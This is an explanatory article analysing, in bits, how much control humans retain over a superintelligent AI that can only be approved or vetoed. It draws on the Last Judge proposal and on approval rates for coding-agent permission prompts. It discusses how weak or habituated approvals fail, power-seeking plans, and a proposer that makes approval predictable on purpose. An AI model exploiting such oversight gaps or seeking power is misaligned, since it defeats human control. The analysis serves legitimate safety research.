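# Information-theoretic limits on steering a superintelligence by binary approval

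## The question and the units it is measured in

Binary approval is a way of controlling an AI system in which the system proposes plans and a person can only accept or reject them. People discuss it mostly for superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking, including planning. Nobody could write a plan as good as the system's or safely edit one, so the person can only answer yes or no. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can be used to calculate how much of the final outcome those answers can determine.

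The *proposer* is the AI system that searches for plans and puts them to a person. The *approver* is the person or group that answers. The *fallback* is what happens if the approver rejects every proposal, which is usually that nothing is done. In a town that floods every spring, for example, the proposer might model the river in more detail than any engineer can follow and recommend one scheme of dams and embankments. The town council, as approver, can answer only yes or no, whatever else its members think about the river, and a no leaves the river as it was.

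Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of system that might face such a vote. As Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), her notes for a reading group on the book, a *genie* carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, while a *sovereign* acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Because a sovereign's owner may never get to give another command, Bostrom thought it prudent to preview the predicted outcome before launch and let a reviewer veto it. The reviewer could use this veto only a few times before the whole project ended.

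Grace doubts that a preview would help much. The future is too large to show anyone in full, so the system has to choose which details to point out, and it won't know which to choose if it doesn't know where it is wrong about human values. Her doubt is about whether the approver can judge well. Counting bits addresses the more basic question of how much the approver's answer could achieve even with perfect judgment.

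### The Last Judge and the three tries

The bit count comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wished to be, and act where those improved wishes agree. Since the programmers might have got this wrong, he considered letting them look at the predicted result before setting the system irrevocably in motion. Or they could appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the outcome and "return one bit of information, 1 or 0". He left open whether the finished theory would call for such a judge and warned that setting one up safely would be hard.

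What if the judge says no? The programmers could try another design, and then another, and Yudkowsky saw the danger in this. Someone who flips through acceptable designs looking for the one that suits them best is "gerrymandering" the future. He would allow at least three tries, "equating to 1.6 bits of influence over the future". The figure is the base-2 logarithm of three, 1.585, rounded up. He told programmers to be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen designs, which on the same arithmetic would be 4 bits. A first failure, in his view, should send them back to rethink the whole strategy. (His 1.6 counts only which of the three designs goes ahead. If the programmers may also reject all three and stop, there are four possible endings and the ceiling is 2 bits.)

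He wanted the number to be small. He wrote that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He also distrusted the judge's judgment. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would recoil from much of it, including interracial marriage, and might well have vetoed it. He thought that something in a good future will horrify people now, and that a judge with fine control would remove it.

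Such a small channel made sense in that design because human wishes were supposed to enter elsewhere. The system would model the minds of billions of people and take its aims from them, and the judge's one bit was a last check on the result. Without that modelling, if the proposer's plans come from a process that nobody has tied to human wishes, the judge's one bit, or 1.6 bits, is all that people contribute. Yudkowsky asked whether the judge's say was small enough to be fair to everyone else, but binary approval in general raises the question of whether that say is large enough to count as control.

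Both questions assume that the veto works. A later LessWrong essay, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI...*, describes ways it might fail: the switch could be faulty, or a team racing a dangerous rival could disable a judge who keeps saying no. A count of bits is an upper limit on an answer's effect, which is zero if the switch is broken.

### Bits, entropy, mutual information and divergence

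A *bit* is the information in one answer to a question whose two answers are equally likely. Two such answers can single out one item among four, and ten can single out one among 1,024. In general, picking one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits, which need not be a whole number.

Real answers are seldom equally likely, and *entropy* allows for this. It is the average amount of information that someone gains on learning the value of an uncertain quantity X:

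H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Suppose a town owns an empty plot, and an outsider assigns probability 1/2 to the council wanting a park, 1/4 to a school, and 1/8 each to a market and a car park. The entropy of the council's wish is 1.75 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits it would be if all four were equally likely. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most 1 bit, and predictability can reduce that by a larger share. An approver who says yes nine times in ten supplies about 0.47 bits per answer, and one who always says yes supplies none.

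*Mutual information* measures how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another. Write W for what the approver wants and O for what finally happens. Then

I(W;O) = H(O) − H(O|W)

where H(O|W) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, for someone who knows what the approver wants. Say the proposer suggests a park, and the council accepts if it wants a park and otherwise leaves the plot empty. Park and empty plot are equally likely, so H(O) is 1 bit. Anyone who knew the council's wish could predict the result, so H(O|W) is zero, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The other 0.75 bits of the wish leave no trace. An empty plot shows that the council did not want a park, and gives no hint that it wanted a school.

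Errors reduce the mutual information. If a clerk records the opposite of the council's vote one time in ten, H(O|W) rises to 0.47 bits and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits, a loss of nearly half.

The last of the standard measures, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, expresses how far one probability distribution P departs from a reference distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

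For binary approval, the natural reference is the *base distribution*, the probabilities with which the proposer would produce each plan if nobody judged them. Suppose the proposer has eight equally likely designs for the plot. The council's *acceptance set*, every plan it would accept if shown it, contains two of the eight. Discarding the other six raises the probability of each remaining design from 1/8 to 1/2. This is a ratio of four, so the divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

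The same holds for any acceptance set A. If the base distribution gives A a total probability P(A), discarding every plan outside A multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by 1/P(A), so the divergence is −log₂ P(A). A test that one plan in a thousand would pass therefore produces a divergence of about 10 bits, regardless of how the plans in A differ from one another.

### Optimization power

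In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring in bits how strongly a mind or other process steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by its preferences, as the one that came about. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. When outcomes are not equally likely, the probability of doing at least this well by default replaces the fraction.

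Yudkowsky applied the measure to plans as well as outcomes. For a plan, it is how improbable it is that one picked at random from all possible plans would have such high expected value. This is the version that matters for a proposer.

The measure has known weaknesses. It uses only the order of preference, so the second best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* finds that one natural way to account for degrees of value fails, because adding a terrible outcome that never occurs can make the score arbitrarily low. A commenter there imagines two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They take the same effort to press but get vastly different scores. The commenter also thinks that choosing the default distribution is nearly the whole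 problem.

That last objection is weaker here than for optimization in general, because the plans a proposer would produce without a judge provide a default. But the number of bits still depends heavily on the default. Yudkowsky observed that people tend to take basic intelligence for granted and are impressed only by what exceeds it. Similarly, a good plan may be one in a billion among random strings of instructions but one in ten among the plans of a proposer that already works sensibly. Finding it takes about 30 bits in the first case and about 3 in the second.

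### Influence and selection

Out of these measures come the two quantities that an account of binary approval has to keep apart.

*Influence*, measured in bits, is the mutual information between what the approver wants and what finally happens. It is high when approvers with different wishes would get different outcomes.

*Selection*, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of candidate plans that would pass a test, so it is higher when fewer of them would pass.

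In the three-try example, the two numbers agree. If the three designs were drawn up blindly, each is equally likely to be the programmers' favourite, so their taste has 1.58 bits of influence over which one goes ahead. The favourite is also the best of three by their standards, which puts it in the top third and amounts to 1.58 bits of selection. This agreement depends on the designs being drawn up blindly, which a superintelligent proposer does not do.

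In an invented example, a proposer designs bridges, and only one in 1,024 designs from its base distribution would stand up under load. The approver accepts only bridges that stand. The proposer understands bridges, so it discards the failures itself and submits a sound design, which the approver accepts. The design has passed a test worth 10 bits of selection, but all of that selection took place in the proposer's search. The approver's influence is zero, because any other approver would also have rejected a bridge that falls and accepted this one. The approver may still be delighted with the bridge, since influence measures only whether the result depended on what this approver wanted.

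Influence can also exceed selection, so neither quantity limits the other. Suppose the bridge comes in ten colours and each approver detests exactly one, with every colour equally likely. The proposer always submits a red bridge. Nine approvers in ten accept it, and the tenth gets no bridge. Each approver's test passes nine colours out of ten, which is only 0.15 bits of selection, but the influence is 0.47 bits because the rare refusal changes the outcome completely.

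Selection and influence can both be written as divergences, and they differ only in their baseline. Selection is the divergence between the plans that pass the test and the plans the proposer would have produced with nobody judging. Influence is the average, over all possible approvers, of the divergence between the outcomes a particular approver would get and the outcomes averaged over all approvers.

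Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that it should take less "influence" to keep humanity out of a narrow slice of possible futures than to steer humanity into one. By influence he meant the pressure an AI system applies to the world, which is closer to selection. Avoiding a slice that holds a thousandth of all futures takes 0.0014 bits of selection, while hitting it takes almost 10. A veto is well suited to avoiding such a slice, but it is much less clear that it can steer into one, since one yes or no carries at most one bit and a good plan may be far rarer than one in a thousand. The proposer has to supply any selection that the approver's answers do not, either through its search or through the plans it was already inclined to produce.

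## What a single yes or no can carry

Suppose the proposer puts forward one plan and the approver answers once. If the proposer knows nothing about what the approver wants, so that neither the plan nor the fallback depends on it, the approver's influence on the outcome is at most 1 bit, and much less if the answer is easy to predict. Nobody seems to have published this bound for the approval of an AI system's plans, but it follows in a few lines from standard information theory.

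### The one-bit bound

Let A now stand for the answer, with W still for what the approver wants and O for what finally happens. Let p be the probability of a yes, as estimated by an outsider who knows the plan but not the approver's wishes. With only two possible answers, the entropy formula becomes

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

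The proof has three steps. First, W affects O only through A. If the town council says yes to the dams, what happens next depends on the river, the weather and the builders, and no longer on what the council would have liked. Second, a standard result called the data processing inequality applies to any such chain: later steps can lose information about W but can't add any that A lacked. So I(W;O) ≤ I(W;A). Third, I(W;A) equals H(A) − H(A|W), and H(A|W) is never negative, so I(W;A) is at most H(A), which is h(p). Together these give

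I(W;O) ≤ I(W;A) ≤ h(p) ≤ 1 bit

The approver gets the full h(p) if their wishes settle the answer completely and the outcome shows which answer they gave.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the plan or the complexity of the wishes. The council may have a thousand-page vision of the town, and the dams may shape the valley for a century, but at most one bit of information about that vision affects what gets built. Choosing the plan at random doesn't raise this limit, because the bound holds for every plan that might be chosen. The bound fails only if the wishes affect the outcome by another route. For example, the approver might explain a refusal, or the proposer might study the approver and build the approver's wishes into the plan before asking.

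*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) proves a similar bound for the human feedback used to train language models. Cao divides feedback into two steps. A person's values shape an internal judgment, and the judgment then produces a signal such as a rating. The system can't receive more information about the person's values than the step with the lower capacity transmits. Cao expects that to be the first step in most cases. Under binary approval, the second step transmits at most 1 bit, however rich the judgment is.

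Cao also derives a minimum error rate. If a person might want any of M things, all equally likely, and the feedback conveys at most C bits, a system guessing what the person wants will be wrong with probability at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M. For one yes or no and 1,024 possibilities, that is 80%. The true minimum in this case is higher, because a single answer can lead to only two different guesses, which gives the system at most a 2 in 1,024 chance of being right.

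### Predictable answers

The bound falls quickly as the answer becomes easier to foresee.

| Probability of a yes | Bits from a yes | Bits from a no | Average bits per answer, h(p) | Answers needed for 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 93% | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 88 |

An observer learns almost nothing from a yes they already expected. At an approval rate of 99.9%, 999 out of 1,000 possible approvers would say yes, so the same plan goes ahead however much they differ in other ways. A no provides about 10 bits because it singles out the one approver in a thousand who objects, but it is so rare that it adds only about 0.01 bits to the average information per answer.

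The figure of 0.011 bits describes how much the wishes of approvers in general shape what happens. It poorly describes the situation of an approver who objects, because their veto decides the outcome.

### How a rare yes can select ten bits

The same arithmetic looks paradoxical when approvals are rare, because answers that carry little information on average can still select strongly. Suppose an editor reads unsolicited novels, of which one in 1,000 is fit to print. A yes puts a novel in the top thousandth, which is about 10 bits of selection. But h(0.001) is the same as h(0.999), so the editor's answers carry only 0.011 bits on average.

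They do it by being numerous. If each novel passes with probability p, the editor reads 1/p of them on average before finding one, and the total entropy of those answers is

h(p)/p = log₂(1/p) + ((1 − p)/p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) ≈ log₂(1/p) + 1.44

where the approximation holds for small p and 1.44 is log₂ e. With p at one in 1,000, the total is 11.4 bits. The final yes supplies 9.97 of them, which is exactly the selection. The other 1.44 come from the rejections, of which there are 999 on average, at 0.00144 bits each.

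The share of the 11.4 bits that counts as influence depends on how much editors disagree. If every editor would print the same novel, taste has no influence, as with the bridges that every approver judged alike. If instead each novel has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance with each editor, taste decides which novel in the pile gets published, and influence is the full 11.4 bits.

The editor can't get this result from a single answer. Someone who may look at only one novel, drawn blindly from the pile, will print nothing 999 times in 1,000. To make one review enough, somebody has to sort the pile beforehand. If the proposer does that well, the editor's yes becomes foreseeable and the answer again carries next to nothing. (A proposer with its own aims might make the yes foreseeable on purpose.)

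### Judges who make mistakes

So far the approver has always known their own mind. Now suppose their wishes settle a right answer, V, but the answer they give is wrong a fraction e of the time, equally often in both directions. The information that gets through is

I(V;A) = H(A) − H(A|V) = H(A) − h(e) ≤ 1 − h(e)

An approver who errs 10% of the time conveys at most 0.53 bits per answer. At a 20% error rate the limit is 0.28 bits, and at 50% it is zero, because the answers are then random.

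Errors remove a larger share of the information when one answer is usually right. If 97% of plans deserve a yes, a flawless approver conveys 0.19 bits per answer, and one who errs 10% of the time conveys 0.07. The second approver refuses about 12% of plans, and nearly four in five of those refusals are mistakes.

It is hard to measure how often experts misjudge complicated plans, because the right answer is usually unknown, but agreement between experts gives a rough idea. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers individually scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same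 proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Picking the better of two proposals is also a binary answer, so if every disagreement counts as an error, an expert's answer conveys 1 − h(0.23), or about 0.22 bits.

Most judgments would carry less information, because those 92 pairs are the ones with a clear favourite. Before the discussions and the filtering, Baig and colleagues found only 53% agreement, or about 0.003 bits. Agreement was 83%, or 0.34 bits, on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, which allows a more common measure of agreement.

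Agreement also differs from accuracy, because when two experts disagree, either may be wrong. Suppose each pair has a right answer and the experts make errors independently and at the same rate. Agreement of 77% then implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time and that each judgment carries 0.44 bits about the right answer, twice the first estimate.

Some disagreement isn't error. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, or combined them differently. The researchers in this last group wanted different things, and influence is supposed to reflect what people want. So the 0.22 bits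 are best understood as the information one expert's answer gives about another's preference. This figure matters most when one person judges on behalf of many, as Yudkowsky's Last Judge would.

### Approval rates for AI agents

Software developers already answer yes or no to AI proposals many times a day. Many coding agents, which are AI systems that write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, ask permission before running a command that might do harm. Anthropic reports approval rates for its coding agent, Claude Code, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (about March 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). OpenAI lets a second AI model answer requests from its agent, Codex, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives that model's approval rate. *Habituation at the Gate*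 (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier and later reviews by each of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. None of these sources gives its rates in bits, but h(p) converts them directly.

| What the approver judges | Approval rate | Bits per answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission prompts, about March 2026 | 93% | 0.37 |
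| Claude Code permission prompts, August 2026 | 97% | 0.19 |
| Plans that Claude Code presents for approval | 61% | 0.96 |
| Codex requests, judged by an AI model | 99.1% | 0.07 |
| Code from AI agents, earlier reviews | 30.1% | 0.88 |
| Code from AI agents, later reviews | 36.8% | 0.95 |

Even without error, the figures in the last column are only upper limits, because each rate pools many different requests while the bound applies to one request at a time. If every user would accept 97 harmless commands and refuse 3 destructive ones, the pooled approval rate would be 97%, which allows 0.19 bits per answer. But anyone who sees the command can predict the answer, so the users' individual wishes have no influence. The real figure for Claude Code's permission prompts is between zero and 0.19 bits, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to determine it.

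An experiment by Anthropic suggests that people give many of these answers without making a judgment. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts. If people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones, an answer would carry only about 0.03 bits about whether the command was dangerous, even if half of all commands were. Careful users may well do better, since the testers had no code of their own at risk and Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automated check.

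Still, developers themselves report approving agent actions without close review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when time was short. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

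Higher entropy doesn't guarantee more care. An approver who tossed a coin would produce a full bit of entropy per answer but have no influence. The reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed moved closer to an even split between approving and not approving, which raised the ceiling from 0.88 to 0.95 bits per answer. Meanwhile, their comments on the code became 22% less frequent between their first tenth of reviews and their last. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved over those months, which might explain the drop.

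These numbers are good evidence that routine approvals convey very little of what people want, but much weaker evidence about rare, weighty decisions. Claude Code's users accept nearly every command, yet they reject 39% of the plans it presents, so each decision on a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits. A plan sets the direction of the work, and users apparently stop to read it. A council voting on its one flood scheme is much more like a user reviewing a plan than a developer approving routine commands.

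Nor does a low bit count show that a veto is useless. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the work of OpenAI's reviewing model with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 720 needed review, and the model refused 7. In a separate test on invented cases where an agent did something harmful that its user hadn't asked for, the model refused 90.3%. It conveys at most 0.07 bits per answer because harmful requests are rare, and it still stops most of them. The human answers to Claude Code's prompts have a ceiling more than twice as high, although Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through. Ranking the two safeguards by entropy would put the worse one first. (The model's refusals also come with a reason, which can carry far more than one bit. After 4 of the 7 refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue by itself.)

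All these approvers judged things that a competent person could check with some effort. A developer can read Claude Code's plan and see what is wrong with it, but the council can't do that with a flood scheme that no engineer can follow. Its error rate on such a scheme could be as high as 50%.

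## How many bits it takes to pick out a good plan

Whether one bit is a little or a lot depends on what the council needs it for. Suppose it wants a good flood scheme. For approval, the rarity of good schemes is a better measure of the bits needed than the length of a written scheme. Measured by rarity, the council may need only a few dozen bits, compared with hundreds of thousands if measured by length.

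### The size of plan space

The *plan space* is the set of all plans the proposer could put forward. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a plan is L tokens long and the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^L possible plans, and naming one of them takes

log₂(V^L) = L·log₂ V bits

A flood scheme of 10,000 tokens runs to perhaps fifteen pages. If each token comes from a vocabulary of 100,000, it takes 16.6 bits to specify one token and 166,096 to specify the whole scheme. Almost all the plans that could be written this way are gibberish. A proposer that writes sensible prose has fewer real options at each step. If it had the equivalent of eight equally likely options, each token would take 3 bits and the whole scheme would still take 30,000.

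This assumes a fixed list of steps. A plan that has to cope with surprises needs a branch for each of them. If every step can turn out in b ways, a plan of k steps needs

1 + b + b² + … + b^(k−1) = (b^k − 1)/(b − 1)

separate instructions. With two possible results per step, ten steps need 1,023 instructions and thirty steps need about 1.07 billion.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, describes this growth in a comment on Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a LessWrong post. He imagines writing down in advance everything a biologist would do in a series of experiments, with a different next experiment for each possible result. The tree of instructions "quickly explodes in size". It would also take far too long to work out, because a surprising result often forces a scientist to rethink the subject, and whoever writes the full tree would have to do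 that rethinking for every possible surprise.

Even chess is too unpredictable for a fixed list of moves. Another commenter searched records of games by Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-ranked player, and others for an opening with highly predictable replies. Each of Black's six replies was at least 55% likely, and one was certain, but the chance of getting all six was only about 20%.

People avoid writing out the tree by putting a reasoner into the plan. "Do some science and digest the actual results" is a short instruction that covers every branch. Soares therefore expects that, on hard tasks, an AI system that only writes plans will find no plan, run out of time or memory, propose running a reasoner, or ask for observations as they arrive and return one action at a time. He allows that some tasks, perhaps even curing cancer, might be solved by very fast trial and error. In the flooded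 town, a plan with a reasoner in it might be a two-page proposal to install a control system that opens and closes the sluices as it judges best. The council could read the proposal in minutes, but it would be voting on the control system's judgment.

So the same conduct at the sluices might take two pages or a billion branches to write down. Descriptions of people's wishes can vary in length in the same way. One commenter under Raemon's post points out that people's aims change as they learn, so someone who starts looking for a new job may want something different by the end of the search. A list of what they would want after every possible course of events grows exponentially, but a rule for revising their aims can be short.

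### The share of plans that are good enough

Length also counts details that nobody cares about. Moving a comma in the flood scheme produces a different plan, but the river behaves just the same. If the plan space contains N plans and G of them are good enough, arriving at a good one takes

log₂ N − log₂ G = log₂(N/G) bits

of selection. For the 166,096-bit scheme, if 2^166,063 of the possible texts would do, the council needs 33 bits. The other 166,063 can fall out however they like. When some plans are more likely than others, the base distribution's probability of producing a good plan replaces the share G/N.

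Picking out a good plan takes 6.6 bits, or about 7, if one plan in a hundred is good enough, and 33 bits if only one in ten billion is. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, gave both figures in a comment under Raemon's post, and part of the exchange also appears in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*. Thirty-three bits is a convenient example because it is far more than one vote can carry and far less than the length of the plan.

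A good plan usually has to meet several requirements, and their bits add up:

−log₂ P(works and is harmless) = −log₂ P(works) − log₂ P(harmless, given that it works)

Suppose one plan in 1,000 works, and one in ten million of the working plans is harmless. Picking out a plan that works takes 9.97 bits, and picking out a harmless one from those takes another 23.25, for a total of 33.2. A superintelligent proposer should be able to supply the bits for a plan that works. The number of additional bits needed to avoid harm is much more controversial.

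### Asking an oracle for a hundred plans

Raemon's post is a lightly fictionalised conversation with John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. They imagine asking an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer.

Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any goal, and that most ways of acquiring them are bad for people. Specifying human values takes many bits because they are complicated, whereas specifying the pursuit of a goal by any effective means takes few. Harmless plans are therefore a tiny share of the plans that work. This would be true even if the oracle had no aims, since the list only ranks plans.

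Raemon suggests that an optimistic researcher might propose reading the plans and rejecting the harmful ones. But the reader might not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and might have to read a great many to find a good one. Wentworth thinks many people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. If half were good, picking out a good one would take 1 bit of selection, which a single yes can supply. If only one in ten billion were good, 100 independently drawn plans would have about a one in 100 million chance of including a good one.

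Wentworth gives no figure for the share, and it depends heavily on how the oracle's answers reach the world. One commenter imagines that the answer has to be a chemical mixture to inject into patients. A mixture of microscopic robots that seized power, did the research and came back with a cure would technically qualify. But it would need an enormous number of parts to work together, so genuine drugs would take up much more of the space, and a typical bad answer would be a poison that kills the patient along with the cancer. If the answer is a program running on a server, it needs a good deal of power before it can treat anyone, and seizing more is a much smaller step.

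Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that Wentworth's argument has the same form for every task. It clearly fails for winning a chess game against a grandmaster, since chess programs do this without hurting anybody. Ngo listed harder and harder tasks, including writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. He was willing to grant the argument for taking over the galaxy, but said that anyone who also believes it for curing cancer needs to explain what makes that different from chess.

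A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so one player's choices over a 40-move game come to roughly 205 bits. Very few sequences of moves would beat a grandmaster, but a chess program does all the selection needed to find one. The plan space contains only chess moves, so none of the winning sequences injures anyone, and avoiding harm takes zero bits however rare those sequences are.

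One commenter replied that a general-purpose system, asked to win at chess and aware of the outside world, might arrange to have the opponent lobotomised. Ngo accepted that a highly capable, goal-driven system might do undesirable things with almost any task, but he claimed that winning at chess doesn't require such a system. He hoped the same was true of some more useful tasks, and guessed that it was true of proving the Riemann hypothesis. A proof, like a chess game, can stay within a closed space of permitted steps. Flood schemes and cancer treatments usually can't, so chess is weak evidence that harmless plans are common for those tasks.

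### From 33 bits to 100,000

Steinhardt didn't offer 33 bits as an estimate. He used it to argue that rarity matters less than Raemon's post implies. Going from one good plan in a hundred to one in ten billion sounds disastrous, but it adds only about 26 bits. He thought that anyone who could tell good plans from bad could train a model to imitate their judgments and then use it to search for good plans. (How long it would take to collect 33 bits from human judges is a separate problem.)

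Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that 33 bits would be enough. He thought bad plans come from something in the way the system plans, rather than being random noise around good ones. He compared this to a Go program that loses 99.999% of its games against an expert. Going from a 0.001% win rate to 50% corresponds to only about 16 bits of selection, but nobody should expect to turn the program into a strong player just by selecting its lucky games.

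Steinhardt agreed that 33 bits was "way too optimistic". His 50% confidence interval was 1,000 to 100,000 bits, but he didn't derive it, so it is best read as an informed guess. At 1,000 bits, one plan in 10^301 is good. 100,000 bits is 60% of the information in the fifteen-page flood scheme, as if most of its wording had to be right. That is hard to believe of a flood scheme but less so of a much longer plan or one with many branches. Steinhardt still expected the obstacles to be engineering and cost. He thought it unlikely that people could supply 100 bits and then run into a fundamental limit.

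The rarer good plans are, the more reliable the test for them must be. Another commenter considered a judge who approves one in a million harmful plans. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, the judge will accept about 10,000 good plans for each harmful one. If there are ten billion, the judge will accept about 10,000 harmful plans for each good one. Picking out a good plan in the second case takes about 33 bits, and the judge's test supplies at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, which is 13 too few.

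Steinhardt answered that people can double-check and combine several sources of information. Two independent tests of that quality would supply 40 bits, which is more than enough. The commenter replied that tests of a complicated plan are not independent. This seems right for the flood scheme at least, because if a flaw is subtle enough for one engineer to miss, the next has a good chance of missing it too.

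### Guessing what the approver wants

Good plans may be rare, and the proposer may also be uncertain about what the approver wants. Cao uses Fano's inequality to find the minimum error rate when the proposer guesses which of M equally likely things the approver wants, given at most C bits of feedback.

The proposer starts with log₂ M bits of uncertainty, and at least log₂ M − C of them remain after the feedback. Now let an onlooker who has seen the feedback and the guess find out what the approver really wants. The onlooker first asks whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability P, naming the true target takes at most log₂ M further bits. These questions have to resolve all the remaining uncertainty, so

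1 + P·log₂ M ≥ log₂ M − C

and therefore

P ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

With 2^33 possible targets and 1 bit of feedback, the error rate is at least 1 − 2/33, or about 94%. To reduce the error rate to 10%, the proposer would need at least 28.7 bits.

As with the 1,024 possibilities earlier, this limit is much too generous for a single yes or no. The best possible chance of success is 2 in 2^33, or about one in 4.3 billion. Fano's inequality gives a weaker limit because it covers every kind of feedback that carries one bit on average. For example, an approver who stays silent 32 times in 33 and otherwise describes the target completely also conveys one bit on average, and a proposer with that feedback would succeed about 3% of the time.

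M is the number of different things people might want, so Fano's 33 bits need not equal the 33 bits of selection. They are equal if there are 2^33 plans and each approver would accept exactly one plan, which no other approver would accept. But if everyone wants the same cure for cancer, the proposer has nothing to learn about what people want, however rare cures are among the possible plans. Anything the proposer already knows about people's wishes also reduces what it has to learn from their answers.

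Cao concludes that when capacity and the complexity of people's values are fixed, "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". A label is one judgment from a person, such as a yes or a no. The conclusion is correct if the fixed capacity covers all the feedback about a target taken together, and in Cao's theorem the system sees just one piece of feedback about the target it has to hit. It would be a mistake to apply the one-label limit to many labels. If m answers about the same target have independent errors and carry up to C bits each, together they can carry up to mC bits, and the minimum error rate becomes

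1 − (mC + 1)/log₂ M

For 2^33 targets, ten yes-or-no answers reduce the lower bound on the chance of missing from 94% to 67%, and 32 answers reduce it to zero. The bound is loose here too, because a proposer with 32 answers would still miss half the time. In Cao's analysis of training, the limit on how much a system can learn from its data similarly rises in proportion to the number of labels.

More answers help this much only if the questions differ. Suppose several people judge whether to approve the dams, and each errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. One answer carries 0.53 bits about the right verdict, and three carry 0.86. The total can't exceed 1 bit however many people answer, because a yes-or-no verdict contains at most 1 bit.

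### Rougher aims need fewer bits

Fano's inequality is most informative when every miss is equally bad. To allow for misses of different sizes, Cao requires a set of M wishes, each with its own best action, where any other action increases the loss by at least a fixed amount. The minimum average loss shrinks as this amount shrinks.

Suppose the council wants to rank 13 building projects. There are about 6.2 billion possible rankings, so specifying one takes about 32.5 bits. The loss is the share of the 78 pairs of projects that the proposer puts in the wrong order. Two rankings may differ on a single pair, so a wrong guess guarantees a loss of only 1/78. With one bit of feedback, Cao's formula guarantees only that the average loss is at least 1.2%. The real loss would be far higher. A proposer with no feedback gets half the pairs wrong on average, and one that learns whether the council's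 ranking is closer to some reference ranking or to its reverse still gets about 42% wrong. That one bit reduces the loss even though the proposer's chance of guessing the exact ranking remains negligible.

*Rate–distortion theory*, which Shannon developed for compressing messages with some loss of detail, measures this kind of partial success. Let d(W,O) be the *distortion*, a number for how far an outcome O falls short of a wish W. The fewest bits that can keep the average distortion at or below D are

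R(D) = min I(W;O), over all ways the outcome could depend on the wish with average distortion at most D

I(W;O) measures the approver's influence, so R(D) is the least influence that keeps outcomes within D of what people want. R(D) falls as D rises, and reaches zero once D is large enough that the approver would be content with the outcome the proposer would choose without asking.

A hypothetical flood scheme has eleven features, such as the height of each embankment, and each can be set to one of eight levels. If the council is equally likely to want any combination, each feature takes 3 bits to specify, so the exact scheme it wants takes 11 × 3 = 33 bits. Picking out a scheme that is merely close to that one takes fewer bits.

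| What the council will settle for | Share of schemes that qualify | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature at exactly the right level | 1 in 8.6 billion | 33 |
| Every feature in the right quarter of its range | 1 in 4.2 million | 22 |
| Every feature in the right half of its range | 1 in 2,048 | 11 |
| Three features exactly right, the rest at any level | 1 in 512 | 9 |
| One feature in the right half of its range | 1 in 2 | 1 |

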